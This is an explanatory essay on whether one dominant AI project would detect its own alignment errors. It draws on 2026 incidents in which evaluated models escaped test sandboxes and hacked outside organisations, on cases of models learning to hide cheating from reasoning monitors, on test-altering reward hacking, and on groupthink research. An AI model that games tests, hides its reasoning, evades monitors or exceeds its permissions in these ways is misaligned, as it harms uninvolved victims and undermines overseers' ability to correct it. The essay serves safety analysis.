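# Would a Single Dominant AI Project Catch Its Own Alignment Errors?

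## What would a single dominant AI project be, and what would it have to get right?

A single dominant AI project would be one organisation, public, private or international, that develops the world's most capable AI and has no rival of comparable strength. It would have one set of leaders, and its staff would train a model, test it and come to believe it was aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its developers intend. If they were wrong, no equally skilled outsider could tell them. Whether the project would then find and correct the mistake by itself depends as much on how organisations behave as on the AI, and much of the evidence comes from space agencies, intelligence services and state-run science.

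No single dominant AI project exists. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models, other American companies such as Meta compete with them, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. But officials and researchers have proposed several ways to replace this competition with a single project, and one company could also pull ahead of the others.

### Routes to a single project

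The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal in November 2024. Its report *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the news site MeriTalk, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, and by AGI the commission meant systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Such a program could have no domestic rival and still have a close foreign one. That rival would add pressure to hurry and would have little chance to inspect American models for faults.

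A government could create a single dominant project without buying or seizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law under which the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the supply of essential materials and services. A president who used it to gather the necessary computing power would in effect ban large training runs anywhere else. Whether Congress and the courts would allow this is in dispute.

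Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a draft treaty for an AI project backed by several governments. Its paper *An international project to develop AGI* uses Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up to run communications satellites, as a model. Nine countries would found the project, and members would forbid training runs above 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved them. The plan deliberately creates a monopoly so that the developer could slow down at dangerous moments, if only for a few months. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide everyday business, but deploying a model would require a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not declare a model ready on its own. The project could also hire more than one company, so there could be competing developers within the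 monopoly.

A company could reach the same position without a treaty or statute, most plausibly if its models sped up the work of building their successors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor Gavin Baker had heard from people he trusted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is hearsay, but the possibility doesn't depend on whether Amodei said it. He responded with a long public post defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and to talking about risk.

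### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Public ownership of AI companies became an ordinary topic in American politics in 2026. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over how the military could use the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the declaration as an attempt to destroy the company. People began discussing nationalisation again in the spring, after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public immediately.

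In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would receive voting shares and equal representation on each board, which would let it block decisions. Fortune (2026) considered the plan unlikely to become law. Yet within days of Sanders's article, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

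Reactions did not follow the usual political divisions. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) urged going further than Sanders, while Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for embracing state ownership after years of denouncing it. Amodei said he was uncomfortable that private companies were building AI, but preferred joint governance to government control alone, according to Bolt (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*. The most sweeping demand came in November, when Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called on the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation, arguing that a few oligarchs hold a weapon of mass destruction.

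The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all this. Its author, Adam Thierer, objects equally to "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes. His main argument is that markets are a process of discovery, in which firms try different things and their successes and failures show what works. That bears directly on error correction, though a market that is good at detecting unpopular products may be much worse at detecting a model with the wrong aims.

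Few of these proposals would create a single dominant project. Under Sanders's plan or Trump's, the government would own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies would keep competing with each other. Even if the state confiscated all the laboratories, it could run them separately. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes the force, announced in October, as a body for coordinating federal efforts, though its name suggests a national laboratory. Common ownership could still matter, since an owner with directors on every board can carry the same assumptions into every company.

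The most common comparison in this debate is still the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy. But Gibbons finds the comparison useful on one point, the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model.

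The analogy is weaker on error correction. In July 1945 the bomb's designers exploded a test device and saw whether their theory was right. An AI project has no such test for alignment, because a model with the wrong aims may behave well while its developers are watching.

### Alignment errors and the four steps of correcting them

Developers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of text, then set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model ends up with whatever tendencies earned high scores, and these can differ from what the developers intended. Hastings-Woodhouse uses "aligned" in the usual sense, to describe a model that behaves as intended. How to guarantee this for systems more intelligent than people is an open research problem.

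An alignment error is a mistaken belief or faulty step by a model's developers that leaves the model with aims or behaviour they did not intend. Suppose a team rewards a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of automatic tests, and the model learns to pass by altering the tests. The team's faulty step was to reward passing the tests whether or not the program worked. When the pass rate climbs, the team mistakenly believes that the model has become a better programmer. If a project's leaders want something harmful and the model faithfully delivers it, that is a grave problem of power, but it is not an alignment error.

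To correct an error, someone must notice it, someone must report it, those in charge must accept the report, and the project must fix the fault. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. In the example, perhaps nobody notices because everyone watches the pass rate and no one opens the test files. An engineer may notice but keep quiet because the release is two weeks away, or because security rules forbid discussing the model with the team that trained it. The report may reach the leaders, who dismiss a few altered files as a quirk. Or the leaders may take it seriously and order a penalty for altering tests, but the model then writes programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers, so the fault remains.

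Improving one step does little for the others. A protected channel for dissent does not help if nobody has noticed the fault, and excellent detection achieves little if leaders have stopped listening. To use invented numbers, if each of the four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time when the one before it has succeeded, the project corrects about 66 percent of its errors (0.9⁴). If one step falls to 30 percent and the others stay at 90, the figure drops to about 22 percent, and it could not exceed 30 percent even if the other three steps never failed.

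### Errors that reveal themselves and errors that do not

A 66 percent chance of correcting an error on each try is tolerable for ordinary errors, because they keep causing visible trouble until someone fixes them. Customers complain that the programs do not run, and the project tries again. Most engineering depends on this kind of trial and error. With three independent tries at 66 percent each, the project corrects about 96 percent of such errors.

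A self-concealing error is an alignment error that leads the model to hinder the error's discovery or repair. The model need not be malicious. Suppose training has left it with an unintended aim, and it can work out that its developers would retrain it if they found that aim. Behaving well in tests then serves the aim, whatever it is. A more capable model could go further. Hastings-Woodhouse warns of models that manipulate their overseers or copy their own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's computers. Either could happen during training or internal use, before any customer uses the model.

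Repeated attempts can't be relied on to catch an error that conceals itself. The error doesn't produce a stream of complaints that would draw attention to it, and each clean test result makes the staff more confident in a false belief. The odds of catching it may also worsen over time if later models conceal better or if the project hands more of its testing to the models themselves. Detection may also come too late. Losing control of systems more capable than people would be irreversible, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can rely on trial and error. Developers need to catch a self-concealing error early, while the model still hides it badly and they can still retrain the model or switch it off.

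Nobody knows what share of alignment errors will conceal themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's admission that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". The Forethought researcher who wrote the international plan has grown more hesitant about it, partly because they now give more weight to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If they do, most errors will be ordinary, and a single project could be rather complacent and still get by. If many errors conceal themselves, a great deal depends on how well the project checks for them the first time.

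### Monoculture is not the same as size

Extra checks help only if they differ. Three teams that run the same test on the same assumptions will tend to miss the same fault, so their combined chance of catching it falls from 96 percent back towards 66. Correlated errors are mistakes that several people, teams or models make together more often than they would by chance. An epistemic monoculture is a community prone to such errors because its members share methods, assumptions, data and incentives. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

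A large, centrally controlled project need not be a monoculture. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project give each safety research agenda its own team, since it is not yet clear which agenda will yield results. Such teams might disagree more usefully than half a dozen companies that hire from the same universities, train on much the same text and judge their models by the same benchmarks. Still, the teams would share an employer, a budget and probably a model. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let them merge once one direction looked especially promising, which would be a sensible way to save effort but could create a monoculture. Competing companies also have a motive to find fault with one another that colleagues mostly lack. The number of projects is therefore a poor but not worthless measure of how many different approaches are being tried.

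People who have considered consolidation hold three views on how well a single project would correct its errors. Some expect it to do worse than several projects, because fewer outsiders could expose a fault and insiders would find it easier to agree with one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a related case against developing advanced AI in secret. Others expect it to do better, because without close competitors it would have time to stop and investigate. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), though they are very uncertain about the overall balance. Still others think it would depend on the project's design, which is the natural view for anyone who, like Hastings-Woodhouse, sets out to list the safeguards such a project would need.

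## How are alignment errors found today?

A developer may learn of an alignment error when its own staff notice something odd, an outside evaluator finds it, users complain, or a rival discloses a similar error and prompts a search. The best-documented cases come from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models being tested for hacking ability got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests.

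### Who noticed the OpenAI incident?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May: an agent (a model working through a task by itself) was using an unauthorised message board and had reached the internet without permission. The agents had started the board about two weeks earlier. Nobody made the board's significance clear to the people who later led the security response.

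On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

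Each of the later steps of error correction failed at some point in those six weeks. In May someone noticed the problem, but the report did not reach everyone who needed it. In June the responders had the right evidence but judged the problem tolerable. In July they repaired the server, but the models still tended to look for ways around it.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, though it did not know who was behind it. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI made contact, and according to The Decoder it had already gone to the FBI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI had seen the behaviour before Hugging Face did, but had not grasped where it would lead. It made the connection on 20 July, after a fresh alert on its own systems.

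OpenAI already had a better detector than the ones it was relying on. Current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI used automated monitors to read this text in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little too high, since OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

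### What a rival's disclosure turned up

Two days after OpenAI published the news on 21 July, Anthropic started searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three took place in test environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. A misconfiguration had left these environments connected to the internet. Neither company had known, and two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

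Anthropic took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, using transcripts it had already kept. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's monitoring had largely missed evaluations, where it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The search required no new technique, and Anthropic began it only after a competitor's embarrassment gave it a reason to look.

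OpenAI's disclosure may have led to the discovery of another incident involving its own models. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got online from a misconfigured Irregular environment and exploited a real website, according to OpenAI (2026). This link assumes that Anthropic's warning led Irregular to check.

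Anthropic's search also missed a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access, because the AI agent it used to go through the transcripts quickly overlooked them. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They included a fourth incident, from January. METR had not yet examined anything; Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing the files for an outsider to read. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

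Anthropic took longer to interpret the incidents than to find them. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its task. The models had written in their reasoning that they thought they were in a simulation, and Anthropic believed them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, revised this view. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript while editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's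 beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

This was a six-week delay at the third step, acceptance. Rivalry may have contributed to it. Anthropic's July post listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic. Competition gives a company more reason to search its records, but also more reason to interpret what it finds favorably. Still, Anthropic publicly corrected itself before METR had finished its investigation.

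Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. More worryingly for the future, when Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so this was not a self-concealing error in the strict sense. But when a model reasons its way to a false conclusion, sincerely or otherwise, a monitor that reads its reasoning can accept that conclusion too.

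A separate case that summer was discovered much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started a hacking evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI had made its own mistake about what to permit, but its security monitoring of the network picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations.

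### Errors that nobody outside could see

Unlike a break-in, many training errors have no victim who might eventually complain. One such error is basing a model's reward partly on its written reasoning, which monitors depend on. The model may then learn to stop mentioning bad behaviour in its reasoning but continue to behave badly. Developers therefore try not to score the reasoning.

By spring 2026 Anthropic had found that it had exposed models' reasoning to reward pressure in a fraction of its training runs, and had traced the problem to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models practise on) for about a month and rebuilt the system around them. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that reasoning had still been exposed after staff thought they had removed the sources of the pressure. In May,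 OpenAI had announced a similar accident that affected several released models, according to *AI News*.

Google's version is the most informative because Google measured the effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as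 often as before.

Anyone who had watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Google could tell that it wasn't because it also checked the solutions themselves for cheating. This is about as close as the public record comes to an ordinary error becoming one that hides itself. It happened because a scoring rule was applied to the wrong text, and it required no scheming by the model.

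The August Risk Report also reports that some of Anthropic's traffic ran for nearly a year without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Strictly, this was a missing safeguard and not an alignment error, since it did not change what any model was trained to do. But it went unnoticed for so long for a similar reason. Users complain when a filter wrongly blocks them but almost never report one that fails to block them.

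Staff find some alignment errors by working closely with a model. In February 2026, people at Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who had limited use of a model built for long tasks saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

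The weak point is often how warnings are handled after they are raised. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production training for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Reviewers in any organisation tend to do this after seeing many false alarms.

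### When users overrule the developer

The clearest case of users correcting an alignment error is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas, including some dangerous ones. According to OpenAI's account, published the following month, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of these positive results.

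Complaints and mocking screenshots spread within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. Testers had noticed and reported the problem before launch, but the company gave their unquantified worry less weight than a favourable measurement. Users had no better information than the testers, but there were far too many of them to overrule.

This worked because flattery is visible in ordinary conversation. Users would be little help in finding a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, or one in a model that the company uses only internally.

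### What METR was allowed to see

METR's access varied greatly across its 2026 assessments. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) could query the model remotely, received a little additional information from Anthropic, and ran the model on 38 difficult software tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. This finding is about the model's capabilities, so it offers little protection against a model with the wrong aims.

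METR had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's written arguments for its models' safety in March. It read an unredacted version and judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in places. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the monitoring with modest effort, according to METR (2026). The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

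The broadest exercise was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down, and expected that to change within months.

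The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have silently dropped out, and METR acknowledged that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR could also learn only what the companies knew. Anthropic's January incident had already happened when the assessment began in February, but the company's transcripts of it were still unread.

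In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it redacted nothing.

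METR got much deeper access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. This time the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A project without rivals would not have that reason to redact, although a government could easily find others.

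The companies also decide which questions an investigator can ask. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they were there to understand the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the sighting in late May and the days after 16 July when OpenAI had not yet recognised its own models' work, so for those the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of its failure to notice.

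Some critics think the arrangement is close to worthless. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticizes Amodei's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the sort of access employees have. It argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw at will. Gyges is right about the authority, but an evaluator without power can still be useful to a company that wants to know about its errors, or wants to look as if it does. Anthropic could have suppressed the unwelcome October review but did not, and the January incident came to light because a METR investigation was approaching.

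### Which routes would a single project keep?

The table groups the main cases by how each error was found. The Hugging Face affair appears twice because OpenAI staff and the victim noticed different parts of it.

| Route | Case | Time before anyone noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Notes to an imaginary reviewer, Anthropic, February 2026 | Days | Staff saw odd comments in the model's work |
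| Own staff | Unauthorised message board, OpenAI, May 2026 | About two weeks, then weeks more before an effective response | An internal team saw an agent using it |
| Own staff | Reasoning exposed to rewards, Anthropic and Google | Some or all of a training run | Internal checks and analysis |
| Victim | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Days | Hugging Face's own security work |
| Rival's disclosure | Three incidents at Anthropic | Up to three months | OpenAI's announcement |
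| Outside evaluator | Fourth incident at Anthropic | About seven months | Anthropic was preparing files for METR |
| Outside evaluator | Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | Three days | AISI's network monitoring |
| Users | GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Days | Public complaints |

Consolidation would necessarily end one of these routes, disclosure by a rival, because no other developer would be running comparable models and announcing the problems it found. Lessons might spread faster inside one organisation. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's testers had been two teams in the same company, the second team would not have had to wait for a press release. But at OpenAI, the people who saw the message board in May already worked for the same company as the leaders of the July response, and the warning still did not get through. A public announcement can reach the people who need it even when nobody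 knows whom to tell.

The project could choose to keep the other routes by inviting METR in, letting AISI run tests, and selling its models to the public. Competition currently provides some of the motive, since a company that turned evaluators away would look bad beside one that let them in. A monopoly would need that motive to come from a law, a treaty or its own leaders. Users are the easiest route to lose unintentionally, because a project that kept its best models for internal research or military work would have very few of them. Victims could still reveal errors, but only after they had been harmed.

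The number of rows for each route is a poor measure of how much that route matters, because published cases are a biased sample. Companies rarely publish errors that their staff catch quickly, so the record understates routine internal detection. A company can often keep an embarrassing error private, but not one that involves breaking into someone else's servers. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes so much, and a developer that published nothing would appear to have no errors. Hacking tests are also overrepresented because people were looking for errors there after 21 July.

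The most serious gap is that the table could not include errors that successfully concealed themselves, so these cases don't show how well any of the routes would work against such errors. In nearly all these cases, the evidence was in plain view in transcripts, server logs or the models' own written reasoning, and someone only had to read it. Google's training run is the partial exception, and Google caught that error by comparing what the model wrote with what it did.

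## Would a single project fall into groupthink?

In several of the incidents of 2026, capable people saw the evidence and agreed on the wrong interpretation. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June alert and advised against stopping the run. Anthropic's staff reviewed the transcripts in July and accepted the models' claim that everything was simulated. Groupthink is the best-known theory of how capable people make such mistakes together. It is an obvious worry for a single dominant project, because its staff would have no outside peers to contradict them. But psychologists have been testing the theory since the 1970s and have found poor support for parts of it, so the strength of the worry depends on the parts that remain.

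### Janis's theory and his two Cuban cases

The American psychologist Irving Janis wanted to explain why President Kennedy's exceptionally talented advisers approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In *Groupthink*, he describes a state in which "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that members stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Janis thought this happens less because members fear the boss than because they absorb the group's norms and come to suppress critical thoughts without intending to. Each member also feels an inner pull to find the leader's proposal sound.

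If Janis is right that people absorb their group's view, groupthink makes error correction fail at the first step, because they don't notice the error. If they notice it but say nothing, correction fails at the second step, and a protected channel for complaints might help.

Janis published his theory of groupthink as a book in 1972 and expanded it in 1982. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) describes the later version as a chain of causes. It starts with a cohesive group and adds faults in how the group is organised: insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no methodical procedure, and members who resemble one another. Stress from an outside threat makes things worse, particularly after recent failures.

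The group then strives for agreement and shows some or all of eight symptoms. Members believe they are invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They censor themselves, take silence for consent and pressure dissenters, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. The group then makes poor decisions because it considers few alternatives, neglects the risks of its preferred option, searches badly for information and makes no plan for failure.

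Many people noticed the error in the Bay of Pigs plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly in a memorandum but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to press his objections further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew that three officials outside the group objected strongly, but he did not pass this on. The president invited Senator William Fulbright to argue against the plan, but Janis writes that when Fulbright finished, the president moved to the next item on the agenda.

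Some doubts about the plan were never reported, and those that were reported were not accepted. An independent rival would have had little to add, since at least five people already thought the plan was bad. But a second planning staff with its own standing might have been harder to ignore than a guest speaker. The case applies only partly to AI, because the invasion failed publicly within days and Kennedy then changed how he took advice, whereas a model with a fault that concealed itself would not give its developers a visible failure to learn from.

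Janis's contrasting case is the missile crisis of October 1962, when mostly the same men had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He thought they deliberated well, and he credited their procedure because the membership had barely changed. Drawing on this case and the planning of the Marshall Plan, he recommended that leaders hold back their preferences at the start, that the group sometimes split up under different chairmen, and that outside experts challenge the core members. He also recommended a "second-chance" meeting before the final choice, where everyone could voice remaining doubts.

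Historians and psychologists have since complicated this contrast. Clark McCauley (1989) argued that the missile-crisis group made two decisions: it agreed very quickly on a tough military response, then carefully considered what form the response should take. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, goes further, arguing that the group wrongly assumed throughout that the missiles were part of a scheme against West Berlin, and that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for favouring a peaceful settlement. If she is right, good procedure can fail to correct a false premise that the whole group shares. That should worry anyone running an AI project, because the project's most dangerous mistake might be an assumption that everyone held from the start.

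In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents that Janis never had. He thought that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political losses each might bring, and that the wish to keep the group together had mattered less than Janis believed. Rose lists the study as evidence of politics more than of groupthink. An AI project could have frank, quarrelsome meetings and still judge its options by their political risk, because its director had promised a president that the model would be ready.

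### Which parts of the theory have survived

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) made the most thorough attempt to test the theory on history. They took Janis's seven cases and three more that he had suggested, and described each group with a Q-sort, a method in which raters sort a fixed set of statements by how well each one fits. They rated every group as books and articles on the case had portrayed it, and compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilance. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the ratings agreed with Janis on all seven of his cases, and that Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit the groupthink pattern. The attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit it, although it ended in disaster, so a vigilant group can still fail.

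Tetlock's team also estimated the strength of each link in the chain. Faults of structure and procedure were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, which led to the symptoms and then to defective decisions. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking. Historians who write about a fiasco know that it was one, and some may have read Janis, so their agreement with him about his own cases is weak evidence. The weak link for cohesion is more informative, because the same bias should have made it look stronger.

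Experimental results are similar. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen, 1994) analyzed nine laboratory studies and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. Esser sees a hint in the results that cohesion may do harm when a group is large and its members are bound by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task. In several experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict friends.

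Experiments have given more support to directive leadership as a cause of groupthink. In an experiment by Carrie Leana (1985) with 52 groups of students, those with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's solution, even though members privately agreed with it less. Three other experiments gave similar support and a fourth gave mixed results. But Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, point out that few experiments have produced the worse decisions the theory predicts. A directive leader reliably narrows the discussion, but it is less certain that this usually makes the outcome worse, at least when students are solving a set problem for half an hour.

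The evidence on insulation is limited. By 1998, only one laboratory study, of 45 teams, had examined it. The more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he had not predicted. Most of the support comes from re-analyses of historical cases. McCauley studied eight decisions and found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, similarity among members, and a leader who promotes one answer. According to Rose, a study of 33 international decisions by Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow (2002) also supported the structural factors.

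No study has confirmed the whole causal chain that groupthink theory proposes. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years, and found it ironic that so many people had accepted a theory of conformity without checking it. When Won-Woo Park tried to test all 24 of the theory's variables in 2000, using 64 four-person teams, the results supported two of 23 predictions. The team members were strangers with nothing at stake, so these results hardly refute the theory. Esser thought it was too early to judge it either way.

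In 2005, Robert Baron argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis had in mind, Rose reports, which would explain why its supposed causes predict it so poorly. If Baron is right, finding the symptoms inside a single AI project would be weak evidence against consolidation, because they would be common in competing companies too. Calling a failure groupthink also explains less than it appears to. A Senate committee blamed "group think" for the Iraq weapons estimate, and several psychologists have applied the term to the Challenger launch. Paul 't Hart, who has studied groupthink in governments, warned that applying the term casually to bad decisions turns it into a convenient label that does little to explain or predict them.

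### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

A better-supported mechanism does not require cohesion, stress or bullying. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A is clearly better, but all the judges know A's weaknesses, while each knows only some of A's strengths.

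| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts all three judges know | 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths |
| Extra facts each judge alone knows | 2 strengths | 2 weaknesses |
| What one judge sees | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| All the facts together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

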